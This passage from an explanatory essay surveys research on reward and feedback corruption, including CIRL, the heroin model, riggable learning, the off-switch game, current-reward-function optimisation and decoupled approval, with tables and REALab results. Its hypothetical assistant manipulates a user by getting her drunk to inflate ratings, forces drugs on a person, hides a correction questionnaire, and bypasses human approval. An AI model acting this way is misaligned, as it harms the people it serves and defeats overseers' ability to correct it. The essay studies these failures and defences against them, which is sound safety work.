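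The researchers tested the algorithm on two small grids of 25 squares, in which a few squares appeared to give a reward of 11 but really gave 6. On both grids, an ordinary learning agent earned an average true reward of 48, while an agent using the algorithm earned 64, the same as an agent that could see the true rewards. The agent using the algorithm needed about twice as much training data as the one that could see the true rewards. On the second grid, the best route passed through corrupt squares. The guarantee that the algorithm finds the best policy doesn't cover this case, but the algorithm still worked. Both environments were very simple, and the researchers supplied the distances themselves.

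Choosing the distances between Ana's dinners requires another normative assumption. The designers ignored the drug when they measured these distances, so they had already assumed that the drug could not make an evening much better. If the third dinner had been wonderful for some other reason they had left out, the algorithm would have rejected an accurate 10.

Wine is also harder to detect than a drug that suddenly makes everything seem perfect, because its effects build up gradually. Suppose Ana drinks four glasses, and each raises her rating of the evening by half a point. Her rating climbs from 7 to 9 while the evening's true value falls from 7 to 4. If the designers allow a change of up to 1 point per glass, the algorithm detects no errors.

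## Does it help to treat assessments as evidence?

An evidence-using agent aims for true value rather than high ratings, so it seems to have no reason to get Ana drunk, just as a doctor who wants a patient to recover has no reason to cool the thermometer. If the assistant knows how wine affects her ratings, it can predict that she would rate the drinking evening 9. But it also knows that the evening's true value is 4, so it arranges the dinner worth 7.

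The agent even has a reason to protect her judgement. Suppose the assistant can take Ana to a quiet dinner, which is certainly worth 7 to her, or to a concert, which is equally likely to be worth 9 or 3. Without more information, it expects 6 from the concert, so it chooses dinner. If Ana knows whether she would enjoy the concert, the assistant can ask her while she is sober, then take her there if it is worth 9 and to dinner otherwise. That gives it 8 on average. A drunk Ana would say yes to anything, so her answer would be uninformative and the assistant would choose dinner again. Getting her drunk before asking would therefore reduce its average from 8 to 7.

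A 1967 theorem by I. J. Good generalises this. Neth (2025) explains in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that, by this theorem, free information never makes an agent expect to do worse if the agent maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Information is free if learning it changes neither the agent's options nor the value of their outcomes.

### A goal that only the human knows

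In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formalised this idea as a game, CIRL, between a human and a robot who share one reward function. Only the human knows the function at the start. At each step, both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. The robot's payoff is the reward the human actually gets, but the robot never observes that reward, so it has to infer what she values from her actions.

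In CIRL, the robot's goal is always to serve her, and it learns how to do that. It does not adopt her preferences as its own, so a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should not end up wanting coffee itself.

The human also has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples. A robot that thought all preferences equally likely would then infer that she clearly prefers staples and make 90 of them, for a total value of 46.92, including her own two. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot understands that she is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each and the total is 51, so she gains about 4 from the robot's items after giving up 0.02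 on her own.

Nothing the robot does in CIRL can change the reward function, because the model treats it as fixed and visible to the human. How well this protects against corruption depends on how the robot interprets the human's behaviour. In the post *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Stuart Armstrong objects that the model falsely assumes that people know their own values and act on them rationally, apart perhaps from random slips. A commenter on the post adds that CIRL may be unable to represent manipulation at all, because both players see the whole state of the world, so the state can't include a condition of the human that is hidden from the robot. The commenter suggests adding a hidden state that the robot's actions can affect.

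*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. Its method still assumes that she has full information, including knowledge of her own reward function.

### The heroin model

Armstrong's post *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward* shows how an agent of this kind can go wrong without aiming for a good rating. The AI can either force heroin on a human or leave her alone. She then strongly seeks out heroin, seeks it out, is indifferent, avoids it, or strongly avoids it. Her response has almost no value in itself, but it reveals what she wants.

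The AI considers simple preferences, such as a mild wish to avoid heroin, and compound ones, which depend on whether the AI has forced the drug on her. The table gives the values of the AI's two actions under the four preferences that matter most.

| What she wants | Force heroin | Leave her alone |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly avoid it | −2 | 2 |
| Mildly avoid it | −1 | 1 |
| Strongly get it | 2 | −2 |
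| Strongly get it if forced, mildly avoid it if not | 2 | 1 |

The AI starts with sensible beliefs. It gives a probability of 0.45 to each of the first two rows and spreads the remaining 0.1 over everything else. Even if all of that 0.1 went to the third row, forcing heroin would have an expected value of 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15. Leaving her alone would have an expected value of 1.15, so the AI does that.

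Now suppose that before acting, the AI learns exactly how she would behave. She will desperately seek more heroin if the AI forces it on her, and mildly avoid the drug if it doesn't. The AI assumes she is rational, so her behaviour must match her preferences in both cases. Only the fourth row fits. Forcing heroin is now worth 2 and leaving her alone is worth 1, so the AI forces it on her.

Everything the AI learned was true, but it wrongly assumed that she is rational, when the injection overwrites whatever she wanted before. An AI that knew this would expect her to seek heroin afterwards regardless of her values, so that behaviour would not change its view of them.

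More observation can't correct the assumption, because a rational person with complicated enough preferences could behave in any way. Armstrong concludes that this AI behaves worse as it gets better at predicting her. The AI also doesn't spoil any evidence. It knows how she will respond before it acts, so it gains no information by forcing the drug on her. An evidence-using agent can therefore have nothing to gain from corrupting its evidence, as the hopeful argument holds, and still drug people.

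The model's structure also does not show that anything is wrong. One comment on the post replaces the heroin with a single sock, and the human then looks for another sock. In this version, the same reasoning leads the AI to do something harmless.

### Taylor's objection

Jessica Taylor, whose conversation with Armstrong had prompted the post, replied in its comments that the model does not determine what the AI will do. If we subtract 1,000 from the value of every outcome in the fourth row that follows the AI forcing heroin on the human, forcing it is worth −998 instead of 2. The human would still behave the same way, because the subtraction lowers the value of all her responses equally and she doesn't choose whether the AI forces the drug on her. The AI therefore can't learn from her behaviour which value is correct, and has to rely on its prior beliefs.

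Another commenter described a drug whose only effect is to cure its own terrible withdrawal symptoms. Taking it once does no good, but anyone who has taken it has a good reason to want more. If an AI started someone on this drug, her craving would be rational, but it would not give the AI a reason to have started her on it.

Taylor then considered a case in which the human's behaviour does reveal which outcome she prefers. Suppose that whenever the AI gives heroin, an event occurs that the human can influence. A rational human would try to cause the event if she preferred life with heroin, and to prevent it if she didn't. If she did neither, the AI could infer that both outcomes were about equally good for her and would have no incentive to favour either.

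Armstrong agreed that comparing utility functions requires some normalisation, a rule for putting them on a common scale. He suggested that such a rule might also work for the two halves of a compound preference, but maintained that the AI picks whichever half is easier to satisfy. He had first imagined an AI that estimates the size of a reward from how hard the person works to get it, so that desperate seeking would be evidence of a large reward. Taylor asked why desperate seeking should not instead be evidence that going without heroin is very bad, and Armstrong conceded that this was a good point.

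Taylor's objection is correct, and it limits what the model shows. The AI forces heroin on the human because Armstrong's table assigns the two halves values of 2 and 1, and other values would fit the same behaviour. But this should give designers little reassurance, because her behaviour doesn't rule out the values that lead the AI to force heroin on her.

Normalisation is only a partial remedy. If the designers rescale the two halves so that each is worth the same, the AI becomes indifferent between forcing heroin on her and leaving her alone. A trivial benefit, such as saving a little electricity, could then be enough to make it drug her. In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong also notes that the AI has to recognise which preferences are compound, and that this depends on the language it uses to describe them. A preference for simple explanations might help, but it could backfire,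 because something that just seeks opiates is much simpler to describe than a human being.

### When all the evidence comes from one place

An agent that treats assessments as evidence can also mistake its own error for a fact about the human. Everitt and colleagues report that AI safety researchers have argued informally at conferences about whether this makes CIRL vulnerable to corruption. Some said that a CIRL agent is safe because it uses what it senses only as evidence, and so has no incentive to corrupt that evidence. Others replied that the agent sees only the actions that follow from the reward function, so it is just as vulnerable as an agent that receives rewards.

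Everitt and colleagues constructed an example in which CIRL fails. In terms of Ana's evenings, there are two places, a restaurant and a bar. The assistant can take her to either one, or let her try to decide. In the restaurant, her wishes make no difference to where they go next. In the bar, the assistant always perceives her as asking to stay. It considers two explanations:

- She likes the bar and asks to stay, but half the time she has to leave anyway.
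- She prefers the restaurant and asks to leave, but the assistant mishears her, and half the time she can't get there.

Both explanations predict that the assistant will hear her ask to stay, and that she will remain in the bar half the time. No amount of time in the bar can show which explanation is correct, and the restaurant provides no evidence about her preference. If the assistant thinks mishearing is less likely than hearing correctly, it concludes that she prefers the bar and keeps her there, which is the worst possible outcome if she prefers the restaurant.

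In the paper's example, the agent misperceives what the human does. Wine in the bar could produce the same pattern even if the assistant heard Ana perfectly, because she really would ask to stay.

The example depends on her being unable to express a preference in the restaurant. If she could ask, while there, not to go to the bar, the assistant would have some evidence against its conclusion. CIRL does better than ordinary ratings in this respect, since a person's choice reveals something about the places she could go next as well as the place she is in. But Everitt and colleagues point out that this evidence usually covers only places within a few steps of her. They suggest that a highly intelligent CIRL agent might find situations where all the available evidence favours staying.

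### Forbidding actions that shift the evidence

Designers could let the agent learn from ratings but forbid actions that predictably push its conclusions in one direction. Everitt and Hutter (2016) work out such a rule in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, after showing why an agent that uses rewards as evidence needs one.

The agent takes one action and receives one reward. It begins with a probability for each utility function the human might have, where a utility function gives the value of every state of the world. After receiving the reward, the agent keeps only the functions that value the resulting state at exactly that reward. Its expected value for an action therefore equals the reward it expects to observe, so it makes the same choices as an agent that simply maximises reward.

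Suppose Ana's assistant has two hypotheses about her.

| | Probability | Quiet dinner | Heavy-drinking evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| She dislikes heavy drinking | 2/3 | 7 | 4 |
| She loves it | 1/3 | 7 | 9 |

The assistant currently expects the drinking evening to be worth 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 9, or about 5.7, which is less than the dinner. But it foresees that she will rate the evening 9 once she is drunk, whichever hypothesis is true. That rating will rule out the first row, so the assistant will then believe the evening was worth 9. It counts this as a benefit of the plan and pours the wine. Everitt and Hutter's own example is a chess program that deliberately reaches a losing position with its reward sensor stuck at the maximum, because the evidence will then indicate that losing was its goal.

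The proposed remedy compares the agent's forecast of the reward it will actually observe with the forecast that follows from its beliefs about the human's utility function. The agent may take an action only if the two forecasts agree for every state the action could lead to. Given its beliefs about Ana, the assistant should expect a 9 for the drinking evening with probability 1/3 and a 4 with probability 2/3. It actually expects a 9 with certainty, so the rule forbids that evening. Both forecasts for the dinner are 7, so the rule allows it.

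Everitt and Hutter prove that the agent's average belief after any permitted action equals its belief beforehand. The agent can still learn, because the reward it sees may change its beliefs. They compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not make anyone more confident that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. The agent compares permitted actions using its current beliefs, so it gains nothing by making the evidence favour goals that are easier to satisfy.

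The rule works only if the two forecasts agree whenever nothing has corrupted the reward. To arrange this, the designers could start with a few states they know are uncorrupted and use the agent's forecasts there to work out its initial beliefs. In a simulation with 20 states and 10 possible utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough. An ordinary agent always chose a state in which its sensor reported the maximum reward, while the restricted agent usually had only uncorrupted states to choose from. For Ana, the designers would need to know that her ratings were accurate on some evenings, so they would again have to assume something like the reliability of her sober judgement.

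The rule also has gaps. It covers only a single action and a single reward, so it does not yet apply to a plan to keep Ana drunk for days. The paper leaves longer sequences for future work. The rule also permits some forms of corruption that don't favour either hypothesis. In the chess example, the program is allowed to disable its sensor so that it always reports 0. It has no incentive to do this, but the rule wouldn't stop it from doing so by accident.

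### Direct and indirect incentives

In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter give a formal test for whether an incentive to corrupt feedback is direct or indirect. The test uses a hypothetical second policy that produces the same actions and observations but different data. Suppose Ana's evening went exactly as before, but her ratings came out accurate. If the assistant would no longer have an incentive to pour the wine, its original incentive was direct.

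The rule against shifting the evidence targets direct incentives, but the heroin AI's incentive is indirect. It forces the drug on her because it believes that doing so is good for her. Everitt and Hutter expect that their rule could be adapted to agents that learn from people's actions, but even then it would not stop this AI, because once the AI is certain of its compound explanation, that explanation predicts exactly the behaviour the AI foresees.

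The report cites the CIRL failure as an example of corruption that reinforces itself. The assistant keeps Ana in the bar because it thinks she likes it there, and everything it hears in the bar supports this belief.

Misleading data can also come from an ordinary question. The report describes a robot that finds paperclips easier to make than pencils, and asks its supervisor a leading question that she will almost certainly answer with "paperclips". A more intelligent system would recognise that she would have given this answer whatever she preferred, and would learn nothing from it. Greater intelligence helps here because the system understands how the question affects her answer. The heroin AI lacks that understanding, however accurately it predicts her.

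### Choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, by Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg, examines more generally when an agent can steer what it learns. It defines a learning process as any rule that takes the full record of what the agent did and saw, and assigns probabilities to the reward functions the agent might be meant to follow. The process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it ends up with on average. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change.

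The paper's example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal and would earn a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine. Whether the child can rig the outcome depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Both would say banker or both doctor, with equal probability | None | Uninfluenceable |
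| Each would say either, independently and with equal probability | May change the answer, but not the odds | Influenceable but not riggable |
| Mother would say banker, father doctor | Decides the answer | Riggable |

In the last case the child will ask the mother. Now suppose that asking her carries a 1-point penalty, whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is better than the 1 available after asking the father. The child accepts the penalty only to make the banker's standard the one that counts. This is a sure loss, because the child could have done the same things afterwards without the penalty and been a point better off by both the banker's standard and the doctor's.

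The paper proves that an agent with an unriggable learning process never accepts a sure loss of this kind if it follows its best policy. An agent with a riggable process does not always accept one, but for any such process, there is some way of substituting other reward functions that would make it do so.

Sober Ana and drunk Ana are like the two parents. If the assistant adopts whatever goal Ana gives it when asked, and can choose whether she is sober or drunk at the time, it can choose the goal that is easier to satisfy. It may do this even if the evening turns out worse by both sober Ana's and drunk Ana's standards.

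The researchers also ran a small simulation of the career example, in which each step reduced the reward by 0.1. One agent knew that the mother would say banker, but it still walked over to ask her because only her actual answer could settle its goal. This reduced its reward from 9.9 to 9.5. Another agent knew that both parents would say doctor, so it avoided asking either. Its goal remained half banker and half doctor, and it collected the banker's money for a nominal reward of 4.9. By the doctor's standard, it had lost 0.1. An assistant might similarly avoid asking Ana a question when it could guess that her sober answer would be inconvenient.

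Preventing rigging is not quite enough. In another of the paper's examples, a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess and gives it the goal of winning with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal, so that it wants its opponent to win. The goal is still equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the process is not riggable. But the agent reverses its goal because losing is much easier than winning. An uninfluenceable process would not allow this.

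Seemingly careful rules can also be riggable. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong imagines an AI that meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. The AI works out which is which and, once it is certain, asks the honest guard what humans want and takes the answer as final. If it expects an inconvenient answer, it can avoid becoming certain, or take control of the honest guard first. A similar rule for Ana would be to wait until she is definitely sober and then accept what she says. An assistant that expected her to ask for something difficult would have a reason to keep her from ever being definitely sober.

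Uninfluenceable learning avoids these problems, but *Pitfalls* acknowledges that it requires designers to work out a great deal in advance. If people can change the learning process while the agent is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable.

Uninfluenceable learning also doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave people alone. A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* considers an agent that is certain from the start that its goal is to make its teacher smile. It can't rig what it learns, because it has nothing left to learn, but it still has a strong incentive to inject her with a drug that makes her smile. The heroin AI treats the human's preferences as a fixed fact and updates its beliefs about them correctly, as an uninfluenceable learner should, and still forces heroin on her. Uninfluenceable learning prevents the agent from changing the facts it is learning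 about, but it doesn't ensure that those are the facts the designers meant, or that the agent reads the human's behaviour correctly.

### An agent that doubts her answers

The assistant should presumably allow for Ana's mistakes, given the trouble caused by assuming that she is rational, but Neth's paper shows that this has a drawback too. The paper examines the Off-Switch Game, a model that Hadfield-Menell and the other CIRL researchers published in 2017. In the game, a robot can act, do nothing, or propose an action for a human to approve or reject. The robot wants what the human wants but is uncertain what that is. If the human approves exactly those actions that are good for her, the robot never does better by bypassing her.

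In one version of the example, a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with all values equally likely, so booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If Rob asks, there is a 90% chance that she approves, in which case the hotel is worth 45 on average. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, slightly more than booking without asking.

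Now suppose that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not she would like the hotel. The expected value of asking becomes 0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 + 0.1 × e × (−5) = 40.5 − 41e, which falls below 40 once e exceeds about 1.2%. A robot this confident in its plan will book the hotel without asking if it thinks Alice answers wrongly 2% of the time. If Rob were more confident that the booking was right, a smaller error rate would be enough. Neth suggests that people often send misleading signals, for example because they lie or deceive themselves about what they want.

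This is consistent with Good's theorem, because asking in the game also commits Rob to obeying the answer. If Rob could hear her answer and then decide for itself, it would never expect to lose by listening. But with an error rate of 2%, it would book the hotel whatever she said.

Neth also gives reasons why an agent might refuse free information altogether. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent following one may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. An agent may also doubt that it will update its beliefs correctly, because perfect updating is computationally intractable for complicated problems and any physical system can malfunction. Neth raises these as possibilities, without showing that they occur in existing systems or estimating how often they would matter.

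Another limitation applies more closely to Ana's case. Good's theorem assumes that learning doesn't change what the agent is trying to satisfy, but Rob's proposal might change Alice's preferences. Neth sets this complication aside but notes that it might give Rob an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy.

### The assumption about her errors

Any assistant that treats ratings as evidence needs some view of what Ana's ratings mean when she is drunk. Suppose it assigns probability p to those ratings being accurate and probability 1 − p to wine adding 5 points to them. If Ana is going to rate the drinking evening 9, the assistant values that evening at 9p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 5p, which is more than the dinner's 7 if p is above 0.6.

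If Ana gave another 9 while drunk, p would not change, because that 9 is equally likely under both possibilities. The impossibility results show why asking her the next day helps only if the assistant already trusts her sober judgement more. The hopeful argument therefore works only if the designers supply, in advance, a roughly correct account of how each thing the assistant might do to Ana affects the link between what she values and what she says or does.

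They can't avoid this by making the assistant suspicious of her in general. The belief that Ana makes mistakes lets it discount a 9 she gives while drunk, but could equally lead it to overrule her when she is sober and says no. The assistant has to know when she makes mistakes and in which direction.

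## Can feedback be collected so that corruption gains nothing?

An assistant that treats Ana's ratings as evidence needs a roughly correct account of how wine affects them. Designers might avoid that need by changing which feedback counts towards the assistant's goal. The assistant could judge its plans by the standards it has already learned from her, by what she would have said if it had left her alone, or by her opinion of an action it chose separately from the one it took. Each method is meant to ensure that the assistant gains nothing by getting her drunk, even if nobody knows how wine affects her ratings.

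### Judging plans by present standards

Suppose the assistant uses Ana's ratings to train a reward function, which then scores each evening. So far the reward function gives a quiet dinner 7 and heavy drinking 4. If the assistant gets Ana drunk tonight, she will rate the evening 9, and training on that rating will raise the score for heavy drinking to 9.

An ordinary agent scores each later moment with the reward function it will have by then. It maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the situation at time t and Θₜ is the reward function at that time. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues analyse an alternative, current-reward-function optimisation, which Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed for agents that can rewrite their own code. When planning at time k, this kind of agent scores every later moment with the reward function it has at time k, so it maximises the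 sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

The ordinary agent expects a reward of 9 + 9 = 18 from two evenings of heavy drinking and 14 from two quiet dinners, so it pours the wine. If it scored the plans with its current reward function, it would expect 4 + 4 = 8 from the wine and would book the dinners. It would still predict that Ana will praise the wine, but her praise would affect only later reward functions, which it doesn't use to score today's plan.

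This helps only if the present reward function is roughly right. If Ana was drunk when she gave some of her earlier ratings, it may already score heavy drinking at 9. Or it may have learned that an evening is good whenever Ana is laughing. The assistant can then gain by getting her drunk, even if the reward function doesn't change. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that preventing tampering does not solve the problem of specifying a good reward function.

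### Why the assistant might resist correction

Suppose the assistant has wrongly learned that karaoke is worth 8 to Ana, when she would rate it 3. She is about to fill in a questionnaire that would correct the error, after which the assistant would arrange quiet dinners instead. By its current estimates, each dinner is worth 7, one point less than karaoke. If the assistant takes this into account, it has a reason to discard the questionnaire.

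Everitt and colleagues call such an agent "TI-considering" because it considers time inconsistency, meaning that its later choices will follow different standards. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if it will make all its later choices by its present standards. It expects to arrange karaoke tomorrow whatever Ana writes, so it has no reason to hide the questionnaire. Once she fills it in, the assistant adopts the new standards and books the dinners.

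The paper illustrates the difference with a small grid world in which an agent should collect diamonds. Its reward function wrongly favours rocks until the agent walks past the user, who corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary agent sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. A TI-considering agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. A TI-ignoring agent makes no effort to avoid the user, gets corrected, and gathers diamonds.

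However, a TI-ignoring assistant has no reason to protect the questionnaire from bad answers either. If a wine tasting scores well by the assistant's current standards, it will take Ana there, even if she will fill in the questionnaire drunk and change those standards for the worse. A TI-considering assistant that expected her drunken answers to mislead it would try to keep her sober until she had finished. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it, though both matter for Ana.

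The argument that a TI-ignoring agent won't tamper also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If Ana could read what the assistant had learned about her, and a flattering description put her in a good mood, the assistant might gain by changing the description.

### Testing each rating before learning from it

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns this idea into a practical method. When a reward differs noticeably from what the agent predicted, the agent makes two copies of its current networks. It trains one copy with the new experience and the other without it, then uses its present standards to score how each would behave. It keeps the experience only if learning from it does not lower the score.

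Suppose Ana rates heavy drinking 9 when the assistant had predicted 4. The assistant compares two copies of itself, one that learns from the 9 and starts serving wine, and one that ignores it and keeps booking dinners. By the assistant's current standards, wine is worth 4 and dinner 7, so it discards the 9.

The researchers tested the method in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, each with some way to earn undeserved reward. In all seven, their agents did about as well at the intended task as agents trained on the true reward. The method made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

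In one grid world, an agent has to water tomatoes, but a bucket can make every square look like a watered tomato. The method worked in this world only when the researchers supplied a model that tracked which tomatoes the agent had really watered. Ana's assistant would also need to predict what an evening will be like, as well as how it will seem to her.

The method also needs some initial experience that contains no exploits. Without any, the agent did no better than an ordinary learner in a grid-world test. After 300 training steps in a version without the exploit, it avoided the exploit in every run. The designers of Ana's assistant would therefore still need some ratings they knew to be sound, and the assistant would have to be able to predict from them that heavy drinking is worth about 4.

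Opryshko and colleagues prove that the method rejects any experience that would make the agent's behaviour worse by more than 2ε, provided its estimates of true value are never wrong by more than ε. The guarantee is weak when the estimates are poor, and they warn that a bad starting point can entrench bad preferences. In the karaoke example, Ana honestly rates an evening 3 when the assistant had predicted 8. The copy of the assistant that learns from this rating switches to quiet dinners. The assistant's current estimates score that switch as a drop from 8 to 7, so it discards an accurate correction.

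Ana's tastes may also change for good reasons. She might come to love opera after a few visits, but an assistant that judged opera by her present tastes would never take her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight objectives for systems that can influence what people value. It finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical, so there may be no simple replacement for present standards.

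### What she would have said

The assistant could instead use the ratings Ana would have given if it had not tried to influence her. The designers choose a harmless default policy. For example, the assistant might plan nothing and ask Ana over morning coffee what she thinks of various kinds of evening. The assistant does not have to follow this policy. It predicts the reward function it would have learned by doing so, then uses that function to score the evenings it actually arranges.

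The assistant maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θ′ₜ), where Sₜ is the situation its actual actions produce and Θ′ₜ is the reward function it would have had under the default policy.

| Evening | Ana's rating that night | Her rating under the default policy |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet dinner | 7 | 7 |
| Heavy drinking | 9 | 4 |

Serving wine changes the rating Ana gives that night, but it cannot change what she would have said if the assistant had served none, so it cannot change the standard the assistant uses to judge its plans. This makes the design a form of uninfluenceable learning. The assistant also has no reason to resist correction. If it can predict that Ana would have told it over coffee that she dislikes karaoke, it can stop booking karaoke immediately.

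The assistant may still have an incentive to learn more about what she would have said. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent could seek such information in objectionable ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

The ratings under the default policy never occur, so the assistant needs a causal model of Ana to predict them, not just a record of which ratings usually accompany which evenings. If Ana has only rated wine while drunk, the assistant's records will show high ratings for wine, and it has to work out how she would have rated it sober. Everitt and colleagues say an agent can learn to predict this if the causes of a person's feedback are stable and work the same way under both policies. The designers then don't have to specify how her ratings relate to her true values, which an evidence-using agent would require, but they do have to trust the ratings she would give under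 the default policy.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's design for question-answering systems needs less prediction. As *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* describes it, the system never trains on feedback about an answer that its supervisor has seen, so the answers it trains on can't have influenced her. This would be hard to apply to Ana's evenings, because she has to be there for them.

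What actually happens can also diverge from what would have happened under the default policy. Suppose Ana has always thought she would enjoy karaoke. The assistant takes her, she hates it, and she says so. Under the default policy she would never have gone, and would still be saying that karaoke sounds fun. The assistant may therefore keep booking it. Everitt and colleagues note the general drawback that an agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the default policy.

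The choice of default matters too. If the default were to do nothing, the assistant would receive no answers. If it were to ask Ana late in the evening, when she often drinks anyway, many of the predicted answers would come from a drunk Ana. Asking over morning coffee avoids this only if she judges well then, which the designers again have to assume.

In case this kind of learning goes wrong, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the designers could make the agent TI-ignoring about changes to its learning process, so that it would not resist a user who wanted to replace that process.

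### Asking about a separate action

Decoupled approval, which Uesato, Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses answers that Ana really gives. She says how much she approves of an action, considering all its likely consequences, including tomorrow's hangover, instead of rating the evening. At each step, the assistant draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks her about the other. The two actions may be the same.

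The formal setting is the corrupt feedback MDP, which extends the corrupt reward MDP by letting the agent ask questions. In situation Sₜ, the agent takes an action Aₜ and submits a query Kₜ. The true feedback is Dₜ₊₁ = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ), and the agent's designers choose the feedback function δ. The agent receives c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Dₜ₊₁) instead. The corruption function c depends on the next situation, so an action can corrupt the answer that follows it. A separate reward function describes the intended task and serves only to evaluate the agent.

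*REALab* applies this model to a personal assistant. It defines the true reward by the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation. It also includes her mental state in the situation, so a rating of 9 that she gives while drunk can count as corrupted.

One version of decoupled approval modifies policy-gradient learning, which repeatedly adjusts the probabilities of an agent's actions. Its update rule is

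θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α d ∇ log π(k | s)

Here θ is the set of numbers that determine the policy, α is the step size, and d is the approval the agent receives. The policy gives the queried action k probability π(k | s) in situation s. The gradient ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make k more likely. Ordinary approval learning uses the same rule, but the queried action is always the one the agent took.

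The paper's main result about this rule assumes that corruption is "additive" and "query-independent", meaning that the answer the agent receives equals the true approval plus an amount that depends on the situation but not on the question. Under this assumption, the average update is exactly what it would be without corruption.

In the proof, corruption adds a term to the average update. Because the agent draws the query independently of the action, this term equals the average corruption multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(k | s). The second average is always zero because the action probabilities must add up to 1, so raising some lowers others.

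### If drink raises every answer equally

Suppose the assistant tosses a coin to choose between dinner and heavy drinking, and uses a separate toss to choose which one to ask Ana about. When sober, Ana would rate dinner 7 and heavy drinking 4. Being drunk adds 5 to every rating she gives, and for now we assume her scale has no upper limit.

| | Asked about dinner | Asked about heavy drinking |
|---|---|---|
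| Ana is sober | 7 | 4 |
| Ana is drunk | 12 | 9 |
| Average | 9.5 | 6.5 |

If the assistant asked only about the evening it had arranged, it would receive 7 for dinner and 9 for drinking, and would learn to serve wine. With separate questions, dinner leads by 3 points, as it does when Ana is sober. Serving wine more often raises both averages equally, so the assistant gains nothing from it.

If Ana's scale stops at 10, she can't give a 12. Drink then adds only 3 points to her answer about dinner, and dinner's average lead falls to 2 points. This cap breaks the theorem's assumption, but the assistant still learns the right lesson. Even if drink made her answer 10 to everything, her answers on average would never favour drinking. They would become less informative as the assistant served wine more often.

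This works even if Ana does not know that wine affects her judgement, but she must judge the consequences of each action accurately when sober. According to the paper, decoupling may make this harder, because she has to imagine what would follow from an action the assistant did not take.

### If drink makes her favour drinking

Now suppose that drink makes Ana want another bottle but doesn't make her more generous in general. When drunk, she still gives dinner a 7, but raises her answer about heavy drinking from 4 to 9. The paper calls actions like this "self-aggrandizing", because they raise the feedback an agent receives when it asks about those actions in particular.

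If the assistant serves wine with probability w, the average answer about dinner is 7 and the average answer about drinking is 4 + 5w. Drinking has the higher average when w is above 0.6. So an assistant that serves wine half the time will tend to learn to serve it less, while one that serves it 70% of the time will tend to learn to serve it more.

More generally, suppose drink raises Ana's answer about drinking by x points more than her answer about dinner. Dinner's average lead is then 3 − wx. If x is less than 3, the assistant always receives higher average approval for dinner. If x is larger, the outcome depends on w, how often the assistant already serves wine, so designers would want to start with one that rarely does. The researchers suspect that decoupled approval can still avoid tampering if self-aggrandising actions are unlikely enough at each step, but they leave a rigorous proof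 to future work.

Alcohol may work more like this. Through alcohol myopia, a bottle on the table might raise Ana's approval of more wine without changing her opinion of dinner.

Separate questions also protect less well if Ana is drunk before the assistant acts. Suppose she arrives drunk from an office party and will still be drunk when she answers, whatever the assistant serves. She gives dinner a 7 and more wine a 9, so the assistant learns to serve wine when she is already drunk. Asking her about that situation on another day might help, as in the broader kind of decoupled feedback in Everitt and colleagues' Theorem 19, but decoupled approval asks only about actions in the current situation.

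### Feedback that an agent can push around

On the *REALab* platform, an agent moves around a simulated three-dimensional world collecting apples, and all its feedback passes through physical objects in that world. A typical "register" consists of two blocks, and the distance between them along one axis represents a number. The agent can change its next piece of feedback by pushing one block, or all the feedback that follows by pushing the other.

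The decoupled approval experiments mainly used a task in which small apples are worth 1 point and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Picking up the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. These were their results in 2020:

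| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval with Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval with Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval with policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval with policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

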